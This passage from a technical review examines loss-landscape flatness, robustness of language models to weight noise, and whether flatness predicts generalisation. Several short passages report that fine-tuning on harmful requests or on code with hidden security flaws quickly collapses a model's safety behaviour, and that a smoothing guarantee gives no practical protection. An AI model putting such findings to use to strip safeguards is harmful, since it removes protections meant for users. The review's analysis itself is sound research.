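| 0.25 | 100% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.140 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 0.158 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.183 |

Adding random noise to a model's weights raises the loss from the start, roughly with the square of the noise's size. A hundred-token answer is almost certain to stay intact until the noise shifts the token logits by about as much as the top token leads the runner-up. Beyond that point, the probability of an intact answer falls quickly, because a single changed token is enough to spoil it.

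Measurements on real models support the idea that a model's tolerance of noise depends partly on these leads. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) covers 72 language models with 30 to 600 million parameters. For each model, the researchers divided the margin of each correctly predicted token by a measure of spread and took the median. They then measured how large a perturbation raised the loss on held-out text by 0.05. Models with a higher median ratio tended to tolerate larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across all models and 0.87 to 0.93 among models trained with the same algorithm. The right-or-wrong threshold can't have produced this correlation, because the test used the loss.

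Chen and colleagues base their doubts about the threshold explanation on a small experiment. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for help with breaking into a government database, once with its original weights and nine times with noise of 0.01. The model always picked its most probable token, so any difference between the answers came from the weights. It refused all ten times, but often in different words, so the noise had changed which token was most probable at some positions.

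This rules out the simplest version of the threshold explanation, in which answers stay correct only because every token stays the same. But the evidence comes from a single request, and a refusal can be worded in many ways. A benchmark that accepts any wording still applies a threshold, but to the answer's meaning instead of to each token. A working program can vary less, which may be why the programming plateau was narrower in two of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the deeper cause is that training tends to find flat regions and that low-loss paths connect many good solutions, but they didn't test this directly.

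### Random directions and the worst direction

A model can have a wide plateau in nearly every random direction and still be very fragile in a few. For seven billion weights and noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, the noise vector has a length of about

$$0.003 \times \sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 251.$$

The noise typically moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. The total distance is long because the weights move a tiny amount in each of billions of perpendicular directions. A test with random noise can therefore easily miss a steep slope in one particular direction.

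Along the worst direction that Chen and colleagues could find, all the scores had collapsed by the first step in every model they plotted. They scaled this direction to the same length as a random noise vector. If they used the same steps as in the table above, the first step, at 0.0005, moved the weights about 42 units in that direction, while random noise at that level moves them only about 0.0005 in the same direction. The experiment shows that the scores collapse in this direction, but it is weaker evidence of how far the weights must move before that happens.

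### What the smoothing guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm that any change to the weights can do, including one in the worst direction. They used randomised smoothing, a method that others had developed to protect classifiers from altered inputs. Let $S_\sigma(w)$ be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, when its weights $w$ receive noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If fine-tuning changes the weights to $w'$, then

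$$S_\sigma(w') \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(S_\sigma(w)\big) - \frac{\|w'-w\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $x$.

Adding Gaussian noise to the weights $w$ gives a distribution of noisy models centred on $w$, and fine-tuning moves the centre. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.9, so 10% of the noisy models fail. In the worst case, all the failures lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. A Gaussian has 10% of its probability more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. If fine-tuning moves the centre one standard deviation towards the boundary, the remaining distance is 0.28 standard deviations and about 39% of the noisy models fail. The smoothed score after fine-tuning is therefore guaranteed to be at least about 0.61.

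At $\sigma = 0.003$, one standard deviation is a total distance of 0.003, while the noise vector has a length of about 251. The table shows the guarantee for the distances Chen and colleagues measured between versions of Qwen2.5-7B, starting from a smoothed score of 0.9.

| Change to the weights | Distance | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| Move of one standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests from AdvBench | 0.071 | Practically 0 |
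| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | Practically 0 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | Practically 0 |
| Difference between the base and chat models | 25.98 | Practically 0 |
| Further training by the developer (Qwen2.5-7B-1M) | 152.06 | Practically 0 |

The shortest real change in the table is about 24 times the distance at which the guaranteed score has already fallen to 0.61. A guaranteed score of 0.61 after the longer run on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with answers, would require the model to score 0.9 under noise of 3.14, which is more than a hundred times the size of a typical weight. Chen and colleagues put the radius of the guaranteed region at 0.01, but with these settings the guaranteed score there is only 0.02. The guarantee also applies to the average of the noisy models, while people use the model without noise.

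Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning goes beyond the guaranteed region, but argue that it stays within the much larger basin because most of the distances they measured are below 251. They expect fine-tuning to do less harm than random noise of the same length because it is meant to improve the model. But a distance of 251 is known to be harmless only in random directions, and the training data determine the direction of fine-tuning.

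In their plots, how quickly the scores fell depended on the direction of the weight change. They extended the line from Qwen2.5-7B to each of its fine-tuned versions and measured the scores along it. Towards the developer's own later version, the safety curve looked much like the one for random noise. Towards the Alpaca version, the plateaus were narrower. Towards the version trained on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly while general knowledge, mathematics and programming held up.

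Two sets of code, one with hidden security flaws and the other secure, produced a similar contrast. Moving the weights along the training gradient from the flawed code gave a much narrower safety plateau than moving them along the gradient from the secure code. The MMLU plateaus were about equally wide along both gradients. The smoothing guarantee therefore gives no practical protection in real fine-tuning, and the plateau under random noise is informative about fine-tuning only to the extent that the fine-tuning direction behaves like a random one.

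### Whether larger models really have wider plateaus

Random noise can partly average out in wide networks, so a larger model may look flatter without having learned anything that makes it more robust. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, the researchers moved each trained image classifier in a random direction, by the distance between it and a second, independently trained network. This hardly affected the accuracy of modestly wider networks, although moving them the same distance towards the second network still did more harm. The wider networks seemed flatter largely because they received less noise per weight.

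Chen and colleagues kept the noise per weight fixed, so the objection applies only partly to their comparison. Some averaging still occurs because each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs. Independent errors in the weights partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while the signal can grow as $n$ if the learned weights reinforce one another. The vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 coordinates, four times the 896 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. If the signal did grow as $n$, the noise reaching a unit would double while the signal quadrupled, and the larger model would tolerate about twice as much noise per weight.

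By the same estimate, the 32-billion-parameter model, with 5,120 coordinates, should have a plateau about 1.2 times as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues found one nearly twice as wide, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimate is rough because it ignores the number of layers and any difference in the size of the weights. Absolute noise doesn't correct for weight size either. Mean-scaled noise would, but averaging would still affect the comparison.

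*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that larger models were more robust to another kind of disturbance. The researchers grouped the weights into clusters that shared a value, then replaced the shared values with random ones in the same rank order, one transformer block at a time. When this changed the mean and spread of the weights, altering two blocks was enough to raise perplexity more than 100,000-fold in all three models tested. Restoring the original mean and spread made the damage far milder. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more robust because wider layers can better absorb errors, which is close to the averaging explanation.

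### When noise raises the score

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random weight noise often raises a trained model's scores, which means the model is not at the best possible point for every task. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using absolute noise of 0.001, which is within the plateau that Chen and colleagues observed. For each model they calculated the share of noise draws that raised its score on a task by at least a given amount. This share grew steadily with model size.

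The draws that helped did so only on particular tasks. Gan and Isola ranked 500 draws by their scores on each of seven tasks, which covered mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. A draw that did well on one task often did badly on another, and the rankings agreed less in larger models. They point out that this is compatible with a flat minimum. The training loss averages over many kinds of text, so it can stay level while performance on individual tasks rises and falls. For the same reason, a perturbation test that reports only an average over many tasks can miss large changes on individual tasks.

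The effect also appeared in a small network that predicted the next value of a curve. When the network had been trained on several kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, random noise in its weights produced a variety of plausible continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line better than the original network's prediction. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and noise could not improve it. Noise had little effect on an untrained network. The experiment suggests that noise helps when a model has learned many behaviours and is not yet at its best on the one being tested.

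Some draws will also beat the original model by luck, since any benchmark has a limited number of questions. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, therefore selects draws on one set of questions and tests them on another. It makes thousands of noisy copies of the model, keeps the best (usually 50), and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although running 50 copies takes much more compute per answer. A single selected copy did substantially worse than the 50 combined.

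Many of the improvements were in formatting. On GSM8K, 50 noisy copies of Qwen2.5-3B scored 86.7%. On questions that the original model had failed, they gained 19.0 percentage points by putting a correct answer into the required format and 12.3 points by correcting a wrong answer. About three-fifths of the gain therefore came from reformatting answers that the original model had already worked out.

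### The same gains without changing the weights

According to Gan and Isola, the weights of a large model are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of models that are experts at particular tasks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned this explanation. They first restricted the noise to smaller parts of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. With noise in all the weights, RandOpt raised the model's score on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in any single block also improved the score substantially, and perturbing only one component of the first block still recovered at least 85% of the gain.

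Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and made each "copy" by adding a fixed random number to the original model's raw score for each token in the vocabulary. One copy might slightly favour "therefore" and another "so", for every question and at every position. The researchers selected the best copies and let them vote, as before. The table compares this output-noise method with RandOpt and with a simpler method, a vote among random samples of the original model's answers with no selection. Every method used 50 votes, but RandOpt searched 5,000 copies and the output-noise method searched 1,000.

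| Task | Original model | Noise in all weights | Sampling and voting | Noise in outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
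| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 36.3% | 42.7% |

When both searches used 5,000 copies, noise in the outputs and noise in the weights gave statistically indistinguishable results on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better on three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from producing varied answers, filtering out unreliable copies and voting. Selection matters most for weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 34.3% with sampling and voting, compared with 37.4% with noise in the weights.

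They also found that averaging the weights of noisy copies, instead of letting the copies vote, raised OLMo's Countdown score only from 66.6% to 68.4% and slightly lowered its MATH-500 score. This suggests that the selected copies had not all moved towards one better setting of the weights. If they had, their average should have kept more of the improvement.

Dufour and colleagues also explain why noise in such different places has similar effects. Small changes to the weights alter the output scores almost in proportion, wherever they occur. At a noise level of 0.001, a linear approximation of the change in OLMo's output scores reproduced about 90% of the changes in its most probable token. It reproduced 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Qwen2.5-7B's programming performance collapsed over a similar range of noise levels. The models and tasks differ, but this overlap suggests that noise mostly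 shifts the relative scores of tokens on the plateau and disrupts the computation itself beyond it.

The reply weakens the case for a thicket of experts but does not refute it. Output noise can match the gains without any new experts, but useful models may still exist near the original weights. The reply's language experiments also use models of at most seven billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest density of improvements in larger models.

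A replication on more models found fewer improvements that carried over to new questions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, drew 300 perturbations for each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of GSM8K questions, and tested them on another set. For 12 of the 18 models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original model. On average, only a fifth of the selected perturbations did so, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of a noise draw can be luck.

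Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sides of the dispute. They found that adding one vector to the signals in each layer, the same for every input, improved models about as much as a standard method of fine-tuning. The model seems to have many abilities already, and adding the right vector is enough to bring one out. Random weight noise would sometimes have the same effect by chance. To test this, they trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, and measured how far they could rescale or rotate each one before it lost half its effect. In the models where random search improved any of these behaviours, it succeeded more often where the tolerated range was wider, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Its success rate was zero in the narrowest quarter of cases and 17% in the widest. These ranges describe changes to the signals inside a model,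 so they don't directly measure flatness in its weights.

In the perturbation test, a score can rise at low noise without the model having become generally better. The test averages the scores of separate noisy copies, without selecting the best copies or combining their answers by vote, so most such gains should cancel out. They won't cancel on tasks where most random perturbations help, and Gan and Isola found some tasks like this. Scoring an answer's correctness separately from its format would show whether the noise had only fixed the formatting.

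### Hardware noise and the order of generation

Accuracy under noise also depends on how a model produces text. Most language models are autoregressive: they generate one token at a time from left to right and never revise a token. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills it in over many rounds, starting with the tokens predicted with the highest confidence. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds for use on analogue chips, which save energy by calculating inside the memory but store each weight with a small error.

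One study simulated chip errors by adding noise to each weight in the layers between the embedding table and the output layer. Each draw of noise stayed fixed for a whole benchmark, as it would on a real chip. The study compared two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on eight benchmarks. Without noise, the autoregressive models had higher average scores. At 10% noise they had lost that advantage, and at 30% the diffusion models scored 20 to 45 percentage points higher on every benchmark.

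Feng and colleagues also ran the main matrix multiplications on real chips, with the rest of the computation done digitally. At an effective noise level of 15%, Llama-3-8B fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K. LLaDA-8B fell from 70.2% to 62.8% when it used 256 rounds, and the number of rounds made a large difference:

| Rounds used by LLaDA-8B | GSM8K without noise | GSM8K with noise | Share of score lost |
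|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 10.5% |
| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 3.9% |

With 64 rounds, LLaDA lost a larger share of its score than Llama, which lost 31.6%. The weights and the noise level were the same in every row, so flatness can't explain the differences between the rows.

One possible explanation is that errors average out over the rounds. Feng and colleagues tested this by drawing new noise for each round. This should have helped if averaging were the cause, but it gave no consistent benefit. They then forced small diffusion models to choose a token early or late. In a model with 45 million parameters, delaying the choice from round 1 to round 8 reduced the later mismatch in the text from 0.835 to 0.265. A diffusion model can leave a doubtful position blank until the surrounding text makes the right choice clearer,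 while an autoregressive model has to build on a wrong token as soon as it writes one.

The order of generation may not explain the whole advantage. Feng and colleagues also trained small autoregressive and diffusion models at matched sizes and measured their loss on the chips. At 125 million parameters, noise raised the loss by 0.75% in the autoregressive model and 0.19% in the diffusion model. But the two kinds of model calculate loss differently, so these percentages don't establish that the diffusion model sits in a flatter minimum.

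## Whether flatness predicts performance on new data

Researchers test whether flatter models do better on new data by measuring flatness and performance in many trained models. Most of these studies cover image classifiers. Flatter networks often have smaller generalisation gaps, but this depends on what made the networks different and how researchers measured sharpness.

### How a correlation study works

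Researchers train one architecture on one dataset dozens or thousands of times, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. They measure each network's sharpness on the training data and the gap between its training and test performance, then compare the two rankings, usually with Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, the flatter network has the smaller gap in a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.4 means 70% of pairs.

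The settings that differ between the networks can affect sharpness and performance separately. The learning rate, for example, directly limits sharpness. In a quadratic valley with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is above $2/\eta$, the distance grows at every step. A learning rate of 0.1 drives the weights out of valleys with a curvature above 20, while at 0.01 the limit is 200. But a high learning rate also has effects unrelated to flatness, and in fine-tuning, for instance, it may overwrite more of what the model had already learned.

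The size of the weights is another confound. Under perturbations of a fixed size, weight decay makes a network look sharper even if it generalises better. This probably explains why, in Kwon and colleagues' comparison, networks with higher fixed-radius sharpness tended to generalise better when only weight decay varied.

Training length is also a confound, and may have been one in Urdshals and colleagues' study of Pythia. If test performance improves during training, it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily.

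Differences in training loss can also affect how flat a network looks, and they are easier to miss. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability $p$. The loss is $-\ln p$, and its second derivative with respect to the difference between the two scores is $p(1-p)$. The loss and the second derivative are both about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Further training that cuts the loss to a tenth can therefore make the loss surface look about ten times as flat, even if every answer stays the same. The network may also grow more confident in its wrong answers on the test set, which raises its test loss, so the flatter network has the larger gap between training and test loss.

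### Two large surveys

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tried to control for some of these confounds. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, stopped each at the same training loss, and compared over 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap. They calculated $\tau$ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results. To get a high average, a measure had to work for many settings, not just the learning rate.

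One flatness measure, taken directly from a perturbation test, was the largest absolute noise that a network could take before its average training error passed 0.1. As a group, flatness measures predicted the generalisation gap better than measures based on weight size or on how decisively a network classified its training examples.

The correlations were still moderate. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, single out two of the measures, which combined sharpness with the size of the weights in a fixed formula. The average $\tau$ was 0.360 with average-case sharpness and 0.398 with worst-case sharpness, so the measures put about 68% and 70% of pairs in the right order. Removing the size of the weights from the formulas made little difference.

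In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues found much less support for a link between flatness and generalisation. They focused on transformers, including vision transformers trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of CLIP and BERT. Even sharpness measures that adjust for the size of the weights did not correlate well with generalisation. The measures mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some tasks and hurt it in others.

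In several cases, sharper models also made fewer errors on data from a different distribution. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning at a low learning rate can leave a model in a sharper minimum but preserve more of what it learned in earlier, broader training. If so, the learning rate would produce the correlation, and making a model sharper by other means would not reduce its errors on such data.

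The two surveys studied different networks, which may explain part of their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained their own networks to the same training loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues included 56 vision transformers and 72 CLIP models that other researchers had trained with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and training time. BERT was the only language model in either survey. In later work, even geodesic sharpness predicted BERT's generalisation gaps only moderately well.

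### How large the perturbation should be

Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into one formula. They trained image classifiers in twelve combinations of architecture, dataset and training algorithm. For each combination, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01.

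They measured sharpness at two scales. One measure was the trace of the Hessian at the trained weights, adjusted for the size of each weight. The other was the average rise in training loss under per-weight noise at $s = 50\%$, divided by $s^2$. For very small noise, the two measures agree apart from a constant factor.

Their preferred measure of complexity was output size, which is the norm of a network's scores on a fixed set of images after subtracting the average score for each image. It depends only on the function the network computes, so no symmetry of the weights can change it. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure ordered correctly, meaning that the network with the smaller gap had the lower value. The last column covers only pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and smaller output size.

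| Network and data | Hessian trace | 50% noise | Output size | 50% noise and output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 86.7% | 74.3% | 98.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 36.7% | 78.8% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 36.6% | 80.9% | 83.8% | 98.5% |
| VGG13 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 82.5% | 86.9% | 96.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% |
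| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 73.4% | 88.0% | 90.6% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 41.9% | 53.7% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 68.0% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

The Hessian trace did worse than guessing in six of the eight rows, while 50% noise did better than guessing in all eight. Differences in training loss may explain this. Even with a limit of 0.01, one network's loss can be a tenth or a hundredth of another's, and curvature at the trained weights shrinks along with the loss. Large noise raises the loss far above these small starting differences, so they affect the result less.

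In seven of the eight rows, random noise was also a better predictor than a search for the worst direction at the same scale. For the vision transformer with normalisation, the worst-direction measure ordered only 44.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.4% for random noise. This is encouraging for the perturbation test, which uses random noise.

The last column makes the combination look better than it is, because it leaves out every pair on which the two measures disagree. The error rates in the table imply that between 58% and 86% of pairs remained. Requiring agreement raises accuracy on the remaining pairs even when neither measure improves. If two measures are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree.

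A linear regression gives a fairer comparison because it uses every network. For ResNet18 with normalisation, 50% noise alone explained 86% of the variation in the gap, and adding output size raised this to 95%. For the vision transformer with normalisation, output size alone explained 80%, and adding the noise measure raised this to only 82%.

Output size may also predict these gaps partly because Cheng and colleagues measured them in loss. A network with larger outputs assigns higher probability to its wrong answers, so its test loss is higher even if its accuracy is the same.

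The noise measure was less reliable when combined with the size of the weights (weight norm) than with output size, especially when the comparison mixed architectures. In a pool of 152 networks from four architectures, the combination of 50% noise and weight norm gave the wrong order in 29.9% of the pairs it covered, compared with 2.1% for 50% noise and output size. Perturbation tests therefore need more care across different architectures than across copies of the same one.

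Noise of 50% may also move a network out of its minimum. Zhang and colleagues excluded very damaging perturbations from their study for this reason. In their example, the loss rises from about 0.001 to 5.2 and accuracy falls to 20% or lower, and they argue that such a network has left the basin. If the most predictive noise is this large, the test may measure the wider region around the minimum more than the curvature of the minimum itself.

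### How evenly the curvature is spread

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different remedy. They argue that the total curvature matters less than how evenly it is spread over directions. To measure this, they divide each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the Hessian by the trace, which gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and calculate the Rényi entropy:

$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^\alpha.$$

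The number $\alpha$, called the order, determines how much the largest shares count. Rényi sharpness is $-R_\alpha$, so an uneven spectrum counts as sharp.

Suppose one network has curvatures of 25, 25, 25 and 25, and another has 97, 1, 1 and 1, so both have a trace of 100. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponential of the entropy is 4 for the first network and about 1.65 for the second, as if the second had fewer than two curved directions. Multiplying every curvature by the same number doesn't change the entropy, so the measure for a single layer stays the same when the whole layer is rescaled.

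Zhang and colleagues argue that new data act like a small shift of the weights, which does little harm if no direction is especially steep. This conflicts to some extent with Shoham and Mor-Yosef's soft rank, which predicts a larger generalisation gap for a network with many curved directions. The two measures can still agree in practice because the soft rank also depends on the overall size of the curvature, but they differ in how they treat its distribution across directions.

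The study covered two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, the training settings included two algorithms, each with three learning rates, three batch sizes and five amounts of weight decay. Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi sharpness correlated strongly with the gap, and that other measures, such as the trace and the size of the weights, correlated less strongly. They found the same pattern in the 56 vision transformers and 72 CLIP models from Andriushchenko and colleagues' survey.

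However, they tried about thirty values of the order $\alpha$ and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They gave some rival measures a similar advantage by choosing the best of 13 perturbation sizes, but the trace has no setting to adjust. With 72 models, the best of thirty independent random measures would typically reach a $\tau$ of about 0.16, so choosing the order this way can exaggerate a correlation but is unlikely to create a strong one. Orders of 0.5 and 1.5 worked well across tasks, so a new study could fix the order in advance.

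Their results also provide weak evidence against the volume hypothesis. The logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which falls as the volume of a quadratic bowl grows, correlated negatively with the generalisation gap in all six main tasks (−0.20 to −0.61), so networks in larger bowls tended to have larger gaps. The evidence is weak because the determinant depends heavily on eigenvalues close to zero, which are hard to estimate.

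A perturbation test can measure one version of Rényi sharpness almost for free. At a minimum, with small absolute noise, the standard deviation of the rise in loss across draws, divided by the average rise, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(H)} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{e^{R_2}}}.$$

For $k$ equally curved directions, this reduces to $\sqrt{2/k}$. The variation between draws therefore gives information about the shape of the Hessian that the average does not. At a point where the slope is not zero, averaging the losses at $w+\epsilon$ and $w-\epsilon$ for each draw removes the slope's effect.

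### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness depends partly on the function a network has to learn. In one experiment, they trained networks to separate two classes of points and made the boundary tighter. The networks could still classify new points perfectly, but their minima became sharper. When two classes lie close together, the output must change over a short distance, so a small change in the weights can put points on the wrong side.

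They then trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18, VGG19 and a vision transformer, with and without common forms of regularisation, which are meant to reduce overfitting. The methods were weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, which is designed to find flat minima. The regularised networks were often sharper than the plain ones, and they also tended to generalise better. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, they were more robust to corrupted images, and they agreed more with other networks trained in the same way.

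Among 240 ResNet-18 and VGG19 solutions on CIFAR-10, the unregularised networks followed the traditional pattern of smaller generalisation gaps at flatter minima, but networks trained with augmentation and SAM did not. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data.

The correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap can change sign when different kinds of network are pooled. In an invented example, three plain networks have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10, 12 and 14 percentage points, while three regularised ones have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 4, 6 and 8 points. Within each group the flatter network always has the smaller gap, so the rank correlation $\tau$ is 1, but across all six networks $\tau$ is −0.2. Choosing the flatter of two plain networks therefore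 gives the smaller gap, but choosing the flattest of all six gives a gap of 10 points when the smallest available is 4.

Training loss may again explain part of the result. Regularisation usually raises training loss, and higher training loss tends to come with more curvature. All three of Mason-Williams and colleagues' measures also describe the loss very close to the trained weights. Two use derivatives at that point, and the third averages the change in loss over 100 very small perturbations. Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness at this scale was a poor predictor on its own. Tests with 50% noise usually ranked their networks well, even though the networks varied in weight decay. A test with larger noise might therefore rank some regularised networks differently.

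### Language models with the same pre-training loss

The best evidence for language models comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), by Liu, Xie and colleagues. They compared models with nearly the same pre-training loss, between 3.204 and 3.208 (a perplexity of 24.6 to 24.7). Models with a smaller Hessian trace were more accurate on downstream tasks, which use what a model learned in pre-training.

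Holding the loss equal matters because pre-training loss predicts downstream accuracy well. If the flatter models had also had lower loss, flatness might have added no information beyond the loss. Holding it equal also removes most of the mechanical link between loss and curvature.

Liu and colleagues produced differences between equally good models by continuing training after the loss had stopped falling, using larger models, or changing the training algorithm. They also proved that the noise in small-batch training favours flatter minima among models with the lowest possible loss. For a simplified artificial language, they proved that the flattest of these models transfers to the downstream task.

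Matching the loss doesn't remove every confound. Longer training and larger models may improve downstream accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness, and both also change the trace.

The data were artificial too. Liu and colleagues generated text from simple sources, such as a grammar that applies its rules with fixed probabilities. One can calculate the lowest possible loss on such text, and a small transformer can nearly reach it. The models could then move among near-perfect solutions for a long time. Large language models usually finish training well before this stage, so they may never show the effect.

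### Predicting the result of fine-tuning

*TuneAhead* tests flatness on a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Luo and colleagues wanted to predict the model's MMLU score after fine-tuning without completing the training. They prepared more than 1,300 versions of fine-tuning datasets, with 500 to 25,000 examples each and up to 20% wrong labels. They fine-tuned the model on them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

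Before each full run, one study trained for only 100 steps, added a small random perturbation to the weights and measured the change in loss. This flatness measure was one of 24 features given to a predictor built from decision trees. Nine others, such as the variance of the loss, came from the same short run, and 14 described the dataset.

On 370 runs not used to train the predictor, its root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its predictions were within three points of the true score. Luo and colleagues then used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, and found that flatness and the stability of the loss mattered most.

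This ranking describes how the predictor used its features, not how accurate flatness is on its own. Other results suggest that flatness added little to simpler signs of how training was going. The typical error was 3.38 points with all ten features from the short run, including flatness, and 3.33 points for a baseline that used only the slope of the early loss. Most of the improvement to 1.47 points came from combining the short run with information about the dataset.

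One failed run had a flatness score of 0.408, compared with about 0.6 for successful runs, but its loss was also unstable and its data contained many duplicates and outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed other settings of the training algorithm and cleaned the data. The MMLU score rose from 20.2%, which is worse than guessing, to 48.7%. Because they made all these changes together, the improvement doesn't show that flatness was responsible.

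The study compares fine-tuning runs that mostly start from the same model. Its results support using a perturbation test as one of several warning signs during fine-tuning, but they provide no evidence that the flatter of two separately trained language models will do better on new data.

### Small transformers and a tempting shortcut

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured sharpness in transformers with one or two layers, trained to decide whether the sum of a sequence of five integers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. A transformer could also use a shortcut by checking whether the largest integer was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples for which the shortcut gave the right answer. They counted a run as successful if, at any check during training, the model correctly answered all 2,048 test sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong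 answer.

They trained 30 models from different random starts in each setting. The table shows the settings for which they report sharpness, with the average and standard deviation across the 30 models at the end of training.

| Layers | Attention heads per layer | Shortcut correct in training | Successful runs | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 3 of 30 | 25 ± 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 23 of 30 | 39 ± 45 |
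| 2 | 1 | 90% | 16 of 30 | 42 ± 49 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 3 of 30 | 94 ± 34 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 of 30 | 95 ± 14 |

Chou and Hoang conclude that sharpness does not predict success across settings. The sharpest setting never succeeded, as the flat-minimum argument would suggest, but the flattest succeeded in only three of 30 runs. In seven of the ten pairs of settings, the flatter one had more successful runs, but five settings are too few to establish a trend. The number of layers and the training data also changed between settings, and either could affect both sharpness and success.

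Sharpness did not consistently rise or fall after a model learned the rule. In the two-layer, two-head models with a 90% shortcut, the median sharpness of successful runs rose from 4.72 when they first succeeded to 16.33 at the end of training. With one head per layer, it fell from 3.67 to 0.31. Some successful models later went back to the shortcut, so sharpness measured at the end of training may describe a different solution from the one that passed the test.

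## What happens when training is made to seek flat minima

Correlation studies compare networks that differ in several ways at once, so they can't show whether flatness itself improves performance on new data. A more direct test is to change the training method to favour flat minima. If flatness causes good generalisation, these models should do better. They often do in image classification and in fine-tuning. In language-model pre-training, however, the best-known method does slightly worse than ordinary training, and experiments on small networks have produced very flat solutions that only memorise the training data.

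### Two ways to train for flatness

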